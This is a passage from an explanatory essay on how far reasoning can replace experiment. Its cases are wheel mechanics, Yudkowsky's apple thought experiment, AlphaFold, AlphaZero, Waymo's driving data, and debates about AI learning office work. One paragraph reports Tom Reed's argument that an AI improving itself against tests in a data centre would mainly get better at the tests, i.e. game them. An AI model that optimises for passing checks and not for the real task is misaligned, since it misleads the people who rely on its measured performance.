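People can also overlook information in other people's failures. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, had participants design virtual arrowheads. In one stage, people who could see better designs than their own averaged 822 points out of 1,000, while people working alone averaged 626. People who could see only worse designs averaged just 638, although they spent as long looking. Yet in a simulation of the same task, a very simple program gained from failures, at least for part of the time, by doing the opposite of what had failed, so the failures did contain useful information.

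In the case of the wheel, a person who knows mechanics can go further and find a good setting before the first trial. Take a simplified wheel with mass m and radius r, balanced around its axle, that rolls without slipping down a slope at angle θ. Gravity pulls it down the slope with a force mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration of a freely falling object. Friction, f, acts up the slope. If the wheel's acceleration is a, then

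mg sin θ − f = ma.

Friction also makes the wheel turn. Its turning effect is f × r, which must equal the moment of inertia, I, times the rate at which the spin increases, a/r. So f = Ia/r², and putting this into the first equation gives

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/mr²).

The University of Toronto gives its physics students the same formula in a laboratory exercise. If all the mass is at the rim, I equals mr² and the wheel accelerates at half of g sin θ. If all of it is at the hub, I is close to zero and the wheel accelerates twice as fast. The Lille track sloped at 14 degrees, which gives these figures for a simplified wheel:

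| Where the mass sits | I/mr² | Acceleration (m/s²) | Time to roll one metre (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the hub | 0 | 2.37 | 0.92 |
| Halfway out | 0.25 | 1.90 | 1.03 |
| At the rim | 1 | 1.19 | 1.30 |

The real wheel was far slower, taking more than 20 seconds, because it rolled on a thin axle while its spokes and weights stuck out to the sides. That makes r tiny and I/mr² very large, probably several hundred, but a smaller I still gives a larger a. Each weight contributes to I its mass times the square of its distance from the axle. The innermost position was 6.5 centimetres out and the outermost about 37, so sliding a weight all the way in cuts its contribution by a factor of about 33. Anyone with the formula can therefore work out, without rolling the wheel, that all four weights should go at the innermost position.

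This setting is slightly worse than the best one because the formula assumes a balanced wheel. Mechanics also explains how to improve it. A weight above the axle releases energy as it falls through the first half-turn, so the top weight should sit slightly further out than the others. With the other three fixed, only 12 of the 20,736 settings remain. Someone who had measured the wheel's parts could calculate the best of these, and anyone else could try a few. The 2025 experiment suggests that this extra step helps little, since people who received the inertia theory did about as well on the final trial as people who received the full theory.

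In the time formula, applying mechanics reduces the number of rounds from 25 to a handful at most but doesn't change the latency of each run. So improving a physical device doesn't always take a long series of physical trials. However, students with a background in physics or engineering scored no better on the Lille test than the others. To do better, they would have had to recognise that what they had learned applied to this odd-looking wheel, and then work through the mechanics.

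### Where the mechanics came from

People learned mechanics partly through experiments. Galileo timed balls rolling down sloping grooves in the early 1600s, and physicists built on such measurements for generations. The calculation replaces trials of *this* wheel with the results of earlier trials on other objects, so it doesn't show how far a reasoner could get with no observations at all. But the same few laws cover wheels that nobody has built yet, so nobody has to repeat Galileo's work for each new wheel.

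The wheel is also an easy case for theory, because only two properties matter and the laws for both are known. Derex and colleagues chose the wheel partly because a bow involves many more variables, which makes it harder to understand. Boyd told Scientific American about an earlier computer experiment in which people built virtual totem poles with tools they first had to make. As the task became more complicated, people who could learn from others had a greater advantage over people working alone.

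Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, add that explanations based on reasoning leave out the time and energy a person would need to acquire skills without learning from others. A fast AI could reduce the time spent thinking. It would still need measurements wherever the known laws don't cover the problem or the calculation is too hard to carry out.

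## Protein structures: how far reasoning can replace measurement

Mechanics can replace most trials of a new wheel, but people needed measurements to find the laws of mechanics. Perhaps a much better mind would have needed far fewer. Yudkowsky made the boldest version of this claim in 2008 in *That Alien Message*, a short story with a commentary. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

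The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit per second, and stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Scientists treat the bits as a picture and spend years working out what kind of universe it could show. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently.

### Counting bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so picking one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses takes n bits. The dial in the earlier example had 1,024 settings, or 2¹⁰, so the search took ten tests. A test provides less information when one answer is more likely than the other. If a researcher is already 99 per cent sure of the result, the test provides only about 0.08 bits on average.

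A webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. A physical theory that fits on a page might take 20,000 bits to write down. If the number of bits were the only limit, one image would be more than enough to specify such a theory.

The bits also have to bear on the question, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes this precise. For two theories A and B,

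odds after = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true).

If both theories predict the same image, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many pixels the image has. Most of the 7.4 million bits describe things like the apple's skin, which would look the same under either theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction to consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the program in bits. A theory that takes 1,000 more bits to state than its rival therefore needs 1,000 bits of evidence in its favor to become equally probable. No real machine could do this, because it would take infinite computing power, but the ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on what anyone could infer.

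The story itself illustrates the difference between bits and relevant bits. After years of work on the first picture, an entire civilisation cannot settle by thinking whether it shows a space with five dimensions or a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second picture begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and rule out the leading versions of the other.

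### What three frames can show

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined what the apple video could reveal. Three frames are enough to estimate an acceleration. If the apple's heights are y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the frames are a time t apart, then

a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / t².

At 30 frames per second, the top line comes to about 1.1 centimetres, which a webcam can detect. A fourth frame would help show whether the acceleration is constant. After that, more frames of the same fall add very little.

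Getting from acceleration to Newton's law of gravity is much harder. Under the law, all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Over ten seconds it would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure for this distance is about a tenth as large because the calculation leaves out the apples' mass, but the conclusion is the same.

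Other explanations fit the video equally well. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an enormous mass outside the picture, so a reasoner that favours simple theories would rank it low. Even if the reasoner guessed that this mass existed, it would still have to find out how the pull changes with distance. Gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million over one metre of height, which is too little for any webcam to measure.

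Einstein's corrections to Newton are smaller still. At the Earth's surface they are around one part in a billion, or less than a nanometre over a one-metre fall, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. Astronomers found evidence for Einstein's theory in Mercury's orbit, which shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in starlight passing the Sun, which bends by a tiny angle that they can measure during an eclipse. titotal adds that physicists usually have to build equipment that isolates one variable at a time. Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls, a delicate balance and a sealed cage to measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory.

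titotal also illustrates the article with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

I think these points refute the claim that a video could make general relativity *probable*. But Yudkowsky wrote only that the theory would be under consideration. A mind that lists possible theories in order of simplicity might reach general relativity with no video, along with a vast number of wrong theories. Such a list would still be useful, because someone who already has both Newton's and Einstein's theories can calculate where they disagree and go straight to observing Mercury or an eclipse. That would save many rounds of experiments, but someone would still have to make the observation.

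### Answers that are too hard to compute

Relevant data may still be useless if working out what they imply takes too long. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a computer scientist who writes under a pseudonym, illustrates this with the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains all the data needed, but there are about 2 × 10³⁷² possible routes through 200 cities, so no computer could check them all.

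The example is less discouraging than it looks, because mathematicians have found methods that avoid checking almost all the routes, and have proved which route is shortest for some maps with tens of thousands of cities. One would expect a better mind to be good at finding such methods. The essay itself says that hard problems of this kind don't prove that learning has similar limits.

Its main argument is that reasoners build each inference on earlier ones. A child has to learn to multiply before learning about powers, and a mind that starts with no knowledge must take a great many such steps. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how long the steps would take a machine. One reader agreed that limits must exist but thought they were far above human performance. He would not bet on all of humanity in a multiplication contest against a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981.

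Thane Ruthenis, who wrote *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, argues that engineers could in principle build a working rocket at the first attempt after learning the physics from small experiments that don't involve rockets. He says they build prototypes instead because that is cheaper. A commenter objected that the calculations are too long for anyone to design a rocket engine from the laws of physics alone, so engineers need experiments to find simpler models that are accurate enough.

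Ruthenis also thinks that people have overlooked much of what existing data imply. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He suspects that existing data might determine the design of nanotechnology in a similar way. Proteins are a better test of his view than the apple, because in their case someone has actually replaced measurements with inference.

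### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, or sequence, quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape of a single protein can take months or years. They may grow crystals of the protein and scatter X-rays off them, or freeze the protein and image it with an electron microscope.

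The folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. If a chain has 100 links and each can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A computer checking a trillion shapes per second would need more than 10²⁸ years to check them all.

Choosing one of those shapes, however, takes only about 158 bits, and a sequence of 100 amino acids can carry up to 432. For many proteins the sequence largely fixes the shape, so the difficulty lies in computing the shape from the sequence.

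Scientists tried to compute protein structures from physics. Solving the exact equations is infeasible, because just storing the quantum state of 28 electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers. Approximate simulations are possible, but were too slow or too inaccurate even for proteins of moderate size. Knowing the laws was enough for the wheel because the calculation was short, but the successful approach to proteins relied on data.

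### Fifty years of structures

The main source of data was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured. It opened in 1971 with seven proteins, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. By 1999 it had 10,000 structures, and *RCSB protein data Bank* puts the current number at more than 250,000. RCSB PDB, the archive's American operator, estimates in *Impact* that repeating all those measurements would cost over $20 billion, at roughly $100,000 each.

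AlphaFold also uses records of evolution. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work badly unless the other becomes smaller. Over many generations, the two positions tend to change together, even if they are far apart on the chain. A program that compares thousands of versions can use these patterns to infer which parts touch.

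*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough. The program first searches databases for related sequences and for similar proteins with known structures. It then estimates how each pair of amino acids is positioned, using the fact that the distances must be consistent: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Finally, it places the whole chain in three dimensions and feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

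During training, the program compared its predictions with structures from the Protein Data Bank and adjusted itself to reduce the error. DeepMind also used a trained version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins whose structures nobody had measured. The team kept the predictions that the program rated as reliable and trained a new version on these together with the measured structures. This made the new version considerably more accurate without any new experiments.

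### The 2020 contest

Every two years, a contest called CASP tests prediction programs on proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, progress was slow from the mid-1990s until 2016, and the hardest proteins remained out of reach. AlphaFold 2 entered in 2020. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2's median error was less than the width of an atom.

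The gap between first and second place is the best evidence for Ruthenis. The other teams could use the same public archive, and several of them used a large database of sequences that DeepMind built and released. AlphaFold had a much better way of learning from the data, along with a lot of computing power. The archive therefore contained enough information for far better predictions than anyone else was making.

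Once DeepMind had trained the program, it could predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics chip, not counting the database search. Decades of experiments had covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) used predictions to extend this coverage to nearly all of them. By 2022, a public database had grown to more than 200 million predictions.

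About 80 per cent of these 214 million predictions were accurate enough to be useful, according to a 2022 report cited in Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. A prediction also depends on having the right sequence. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 (about 3 per cent) of the AlphaFold database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with the latest sequence records. The database's managers have since brought it up to date, as Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*.

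AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, so users can often tell which parts to trust. The scores are reasonably reliable, but the team could establish this only by comparing them with thousands of measured structures. The check was slow, as Luuk would expect, but users could then make millions of predictions without repeating it.

### How many measurements did AlphaFold need?

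A sceptic can fairly point out that AlphaFold learned from five decades of laboratory work. About 100,000 distinct proteins had known structures when DeepMind published its method. In the time formula, AlphaFold cut the latency for the next protein from months to minutes, but only after others had completed a huge number of slow rounds.

The evolutionary records also serve as test results. Organisms with badly folded proteins were less likely to survive, so today's sequences come from a very long series of trials that no laboratory had to run. DeepMind's own sequence database covered more than 2 billion proteins. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than 100 adds little. When the team removed both of two large databases, most predictions barely changed, but a few became much worse.

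It's less clear that AlphaFold needed all 100,000 structures. OpenFold, an open-source copy of the program, performed surprisingly well after training on varied sets as small as 1,000 structures. At $100,000 each, 1,000 structures would cost $100 million, a small fraction of what the whole archive cost. The archive already had 10,000 structures by 1999.

The result suggests that the fifty-year wait reflects how inefficiently people learned from structures as well as how slowly they measured them. A better learner might have needed far fewer measured structures, though it would still have needed some unless it found a way to calculate structures from physics. This doesn't mean that a superintelligence could have solved the problem in 1999. OpenFold's developers copied a design that DeepMind had refined using far more data, and they had sequence records and chips that didn't exist then.

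### What the programs still can't predict

The 2024 contest, CASP16, tested the next generation of programs, including AlphaFold 3, on a wider range of problems. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), who help run the contest, summarise the results in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

| What the programs had to predict | How well they did |
|---|---|
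| Single proteins | For most, about as close to experiment as measurement error allows |
| Several proteins joined together | The best models scored about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between the parts |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight |
| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | AlphaFold 3 was accurate to about 1 ångström in roughly half of cases |
| How strongly such molecules bind | Weak (a rank correlation of 0.42) |
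| Proteins and other molecules with several shapes | High accuracy for a previously unknown shape in one of ten cases |
| RNA with no similar known structure | Almost all poor |

RNA, a molecule related to DNA, folds into complicated shapes, as proteins do. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, a study of the contest's RNA results, says that predicting RNA shapes from scratch "remains fundamentally limited". Programs released since the contest may do better.

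A rank correlation of 0.42 for binding strength means that when a program predicts which of two molecules binds more strongly, it is right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This matters in drug design because chemists want to know which molecule to make next. The results for positions may overstate the programs' general accuracy, since the proteins were well-known drug targets and similar fragments were already in the archive. Accuracy falls sharply for unfamiliar combinations.

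Proteins that can switch between two quite different folds raise the question of whether AlphaFold has learned how folding works or memorized examples. AlphaFold 2 has predicted both folds for some of them. Schafer and Porter (2025) tested whether a version of the network trained on fewer structures could find a second fold that was absent from its training data. They conclude in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold-switched conformations* that some of the successes depended on structures in the training data.

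Memorization can't fully explain AlphaFold 2's results, because it was also accurate on single proteins with folds that were new to it. Its training is a better explanation. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Laboratories usually capture a protein in one state, so the archive contains much less data on its other states.

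### When existing data contain the answer

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of data is the most likely reason for the poor RNA results. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. If they are right, a cleverer program would not help much, and laboratories would have to measure more RNA. But the best RNA team combined AlphaFold 3 with an older, physics-based method, and a similar combination worked best for antibodies, so better reasoning may still get more from the existing measurements. RNA may also be harder to predict than protein for physical reasons, and the contest can't separate that explanation from the shortage of data.

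Sequence databases contain little about how an antibody fits its target, however large they become, because the two usually have no shared evolutionary history. Within a protein, AlphaFold can infer that two parts touch because they have changed together over many generations. Scientists who sequenced genes for other reasons were therefore collecting information about protein shapes without intending to. Existing data can answer a new question when the answer affected those data, even if nobody was looking for it.

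The contest tested binding strength more directly in a second round, when the organisers gave the teams the measured structures of the molecules attached to their proteins. The predictions did not improve. The programs evidently lacked something other than the shape, so collecting more shapes may not be enough either. David Wych, in *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem*, similarly doubts that drug companies' private structures will make much difference, because they are more of the same kind of data.

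Some scientists nevertheless expect more measurements to help. OpenBind, a British project, aims to produce 500,000 experimental structures of molecules attached to proteins within five years, about twice as many structures as the Protein Data Bank has collected since 1971. If it also measures how strongly each molecule binds, programs could be trained on binding strength, which they currently fail to predict. Predictions can also speed up measurement. Researchers already use AlphaFold's models to interpret X-ray and microscope data, and in CASP16 such models helped an assessor suggest corrections to three measured structures.

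## Driving and office work: skills that need practice data

AlphaFold could learn from an archive because biologists had already measured the protein shapes it needed. Many skills have no such archive, so a learner has to practise them. How long that takes depends on how quickly practice produces feedback, which is near the fast extreme for chess and near the slow extreme for driving.

### Forty-four million games in nine hours

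AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, began with the rules of chess and random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. It trained for nine hours and played 44 million games against itself, or nearly 1,400 per second. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished program won 28 games and drew the other 72.

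The rules of chess supply all the feedback. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network gives a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. It also gives every possible move a probability, p. The program then uses the rules to explore 800 continuations, which takes about 40 milliseconds and produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the program adjusts its network to reduce

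(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result and the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full formula has one more term, which keeps the numbers in the network small.) The first part punishes bad forecasts. If the network gave a position 0.6 and then lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, but if it won, the penalty is only 0.16. The second part is smallest when the network's own move probabilities match the ones from the search.

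AlphaZero updated its network 700,000 times. If each update counts loosely as one round in the time formula, a round took about a twentieth of a second. The program needed far more games than a human does to learn, but that hardly mattered, because a lost game did no harm and DeepMind had 5,000 specialised chips to run the games.

### Why driving took longer

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, describe a similar loop in self-driving cars. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. AlphaZero went through its loop in hours, while self-driving took more than two decades. They attribute the slower pace to safety, because developers couldn't let each version of the car drive vastly more than the one before.

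Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, started as a Google project in 2009. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, makes much the same point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that nobody can click "refresh" after a mistake on a real road.

Cars can also practise in simulation. Waymo (2017) reported 2.5 billion simulated miles in a year, and Waymo (2018) reported 10 million a day. Later figures, some for real-world driving, appear in Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019), El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

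| Date | Miles on public roads | Miles in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 4 million | 2.5 billion in the past year |
| October 2018 | 10 million | 7 billion |
| July 2019 | 10 million or more | 10 billion |
| Mid-2026 | 271 million with nobody at the wheel | Tens of billions |

The early road totals include miles with a person ready to take over, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But by late 2018 Waymo's software was driving as many miles in simulation every day as its cars had driven on real roads in total. If the amount of practice had been the main obstacle, simulation should have removed it within a year or two.

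Nobody has the rules of traffic the way DeepMind had the rules of chess. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's technology chief, said in 2019 that a good simulator has to behave like the real world, not just look like it. If a simulator replays a recorded drive, the other cars don't react to what the software does. Waymo therefore simulates cars that do react, but their reactions are only as realistic as the model of human drivers used to generate them.

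That model can draw on more than Waymo's own driving. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program that learned from an enormous number of videos. The simulator can generate a tornado or an elephant in the road, which Waymo's cars may never have encountered. Even so, Thirumalai writes in Waymo's list of lessons that "there is no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". Waymo has a commercial interest in saying this, since its rivals can't quickly copy its miles. But the claim is plausible, because a simulator can't reveal a situation that is missing from its data and that its makers didn't add.

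### Waiting for rare failures

Real miles are also needed to prove that a car is safe, and serious crashes are too rare for a small fleet to do this quickly. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026 without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury. A typical human driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. If crashes happen independently, a driver no better than average would still have a clean record with probability

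e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30.

To bring that down to 5 per cent, the cars would need a clean record over about 13.5 million miles. In 2018, when the fleet was adding some 6 million miles a year, covering that distance would have taken more than two years. The present fleet drives over 4 million miles a week and could do it in less than a month. A larger fleet gathers data faster, as extra benches do in a laboratory, but Waymo could expand only once it had good evidence that the cars were safe. A major change to the software can also make the old miles less relevant.

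Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how long a single round can take. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and roadworks. The company stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It resumed the rides in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

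California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. So it took about four months on the road to find out that the repair was inadequate. Faster engineers could have written the repair sooner, but the cars would still have had to encounter the awkward cases. Better simulation might have exposed the fault earlier, though, since roadworks are common.

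Some of the remaining delay will come from the regulator. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably handle roadworks and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on the freeways.

Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 by early 2026, and it operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The slow loop eventually worked, and it sped up greatly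 once the cars were good enough to carry passengers.

### A teenager's twenty hours

People learn to drive with far less practice than driverless cars. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* estimates that a teenager needs something like 20 hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 600 miles, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 450,000 times that distance. The comparison concerns sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill or a fact. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a teenager, the argument from self-driving cars would be much weaker.

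This comparison is unfair, however. A 16-year-old has already spent about 90,000 waking hours watching things move and guessing what people will do next. New drivers also crash more often than experienced ones, whereas Waymo claims to be much safer than the average driver. And most of Waymo's 271 million miles were driven to carry passengers or gather evidence of safety, and the software didn't need them to be able to drive.

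The teenager's example shows that someone with the right general knowledge can learn to drive in a few hundred miles, but showing that a new kind of driver has very few serious crashes still takes just as long. Society lets a teenager on the road after a short test because examiners know roughly how people who pass it behave. They have no such experience with a new machine. The cars in a fleet can also all make the same mistake, as the three cars near Burlingame did, whereas a teenager's blind spot affects only one car.

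### Jobs without a record of the moves

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI-policy institute GovAI, extends the argument to work in general. He says that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have no way to practise most jobs. He is responding to some forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research and then become superhuman at everything else within about a year, largely inside data centres. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself against tests in a data centre would mainly get better at the tests.

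Reed's evidence for the need to practise comes partly from how companies now train their models. Much of the work goes into building practice environments, which are like video games with a score for completing a task. Reed cites the start-up Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week on one environment to correct one observed failure. He thinks companies wouldn't have to add skills one at a time if skills spread easily from one task to the next.

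He argues that the relevant data do not exist for most jobs. The internet contains descriptions of the work and advice about it, but no record of the steps. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For other jobs, training a language model on the internet is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Better sample efficiency does not help if there are no relevant data.

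The chess example supports Reed less than he suggests. Books of commentary also include the rules, and a system that learned the rules from them could play itself millions of times. For most jobs, people lack a description good enough to practise on. No book describes exactly how a particular customer will respond to a late delivery, so Reed's objection depends on whether an AI could fill such gaps by simulation.

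He gives two reasons why it could not. The first is that an AI can't judge its own progress at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, which is supposed to be easy to check, he notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The only reliable way to test whether an AI can run a restaurant may be to have it open one.

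His other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, and often that information doesn't exist until someone makes them an offer. In those cases, no amount of intelligence could extract it from existing data. This is a good argument about launching a new product, but a much weaker one about bookkeeping or handling insurance claims, where success rarely depends on preferences nobody has discovered yet.

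Reed concludes that, to improve their systems, AI companies will have to deploy them throughout the economy or build businesses of their own. Either would take time and money, and outsiders would see it happening.

### Learning algorithms that transfer

Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, accepts that today's methods need far too much data. It says language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a person ever processes. But it expects AI systems doing research at great speed inside a data centre to invent a much more efficient way of learning. An AI that learned this way could then learn each job from about as much experience as a person needs, or less.

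The argument depends on distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can train another network to play Go. Silver and colleagues used nearly identical AlphaZero settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and trained a separate network for each. AlphaZero took under two hours to surpass a champion shogi program and eight hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a human champion. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says AlphaZero was the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

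Those games have a great deal in common, though. All three have exact rules, a clear winner and free practice, so they say little about learning where feedback is slow or ambiguous. Forethought's other examples are better. Engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, yet people use it to do string theory. (People also designed schools, notation and offices to suit human minds, which must have made the transfer easier.)

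Driving shows that an algorithm can carry over to a new skill and still need time to gather data. Alphabet owned both DeepMind and Waymo in 2017. Waymo now uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero, along with large models like those behind chatbots, but it still needed years of driving on roads. Forethought would reply that none of these methods learns as efficiently as a person. That is true, so its case depends on an algorithm that nobody has built yet.

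Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could build one, because they would have no real problems on which to compare algorithms. Forethought replies that they could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test how well it learns very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and badly designed government computer systems, plus a few real-world tasks. This looks like a sound test of whether an algorithm can learn unfamiliar skills. But if the developers choose tasks that a computer can score within minutes, they won't learn how well the algorithm copes with results that arrive late or rarely.

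### Three hundred years in four months

Even a very efficient learner needs some experience of each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, an AI would have 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is right:

1,000 people × 4/12 of a year = 333 years.

These are ordinary working years, so the recordings would contain as much work as about eight careers of 40 years each.

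Driving illustrates how much the practice a learner needs depends on its algorithm. Waymo describes its 270 million miles as over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly 900,000 miles per lifetime. If a driving lifetime lasts 60 years, 300 *years* of driving comes to about 4.5 million miles. Waymo's fleet had covered nearly that much by November 2017, and many years of work remained. So 300 years of experience was not enough with anything like the methods of the time, but it would be more than 7,000 times what a learner needs if it can learn from 600 miles, as a teenager does.

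Recording many people at once would let the AI see emergencies that many experienced workers have never faced. A problem that a worker meets once in 40 years should turn up about eight times in 333 years of recordings. This works only if different people face the problems at different times. A thousand bankers recorded from March to June would all be working in the same economy. If there were no financial crisis in those months, the recordings wouldn't show how to handle one, even with ten thousand bankers.

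Over a career, a person also sees how early decisions affect later results. Suppose that a type of building project lasts five years and that the 1,000 people work on different projects, spread evenly across its 15 four-month stages. Each stage would appear in about 67 recordings, so the AI would see every stage many times but would never follow one project from beginning to end. It might still learn how the stages connect by comparing projects, much as astronomers worked out how stars age by comparing stars of different ages. But astronomers could use physics to explain how one stage leads to the next, and few offices have a comparably good theory of their work.

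Recordings also show only what people did, not how a client would have answered a different email. Waymo found the same problem with replaying recorded drives. An AI trained on recordings of experts might do well until it made a mistake that no expert makes, and then have no example of how to recover. It would need some practice of its own, which could go only as fast as clients and colleagues responded.

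Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, also sees a problem with current methods. According to Transformer, he thinks that experts are scarce and that recordings of them at work are probably too unstructured for those methods to use as they are. In the same article, Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera. He expects that developers would need months of footage to start, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the research breakthrough. If each attempt took four months, three would take the whole year, so the forecast leaves little room for failed attempts.

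### Would firms hand over the recordings?

Many firms depend on knowledge that their rivals lack. Forethought acknowledges that AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but haven't written it down. Cameras might capture some of this, but if each organisation does things differently, an AI may have to learn separately in each one. Privacy law could also stop hospitals, for example, from sharing information an AI would need.

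Forethought thinks money can solve most of this. An AI company could pay a firm more than its expected future profits, or train a private version that only that firm may use. A private version would protect the firm's secrets, but learning would be slower because the data wouldn't be pooled.

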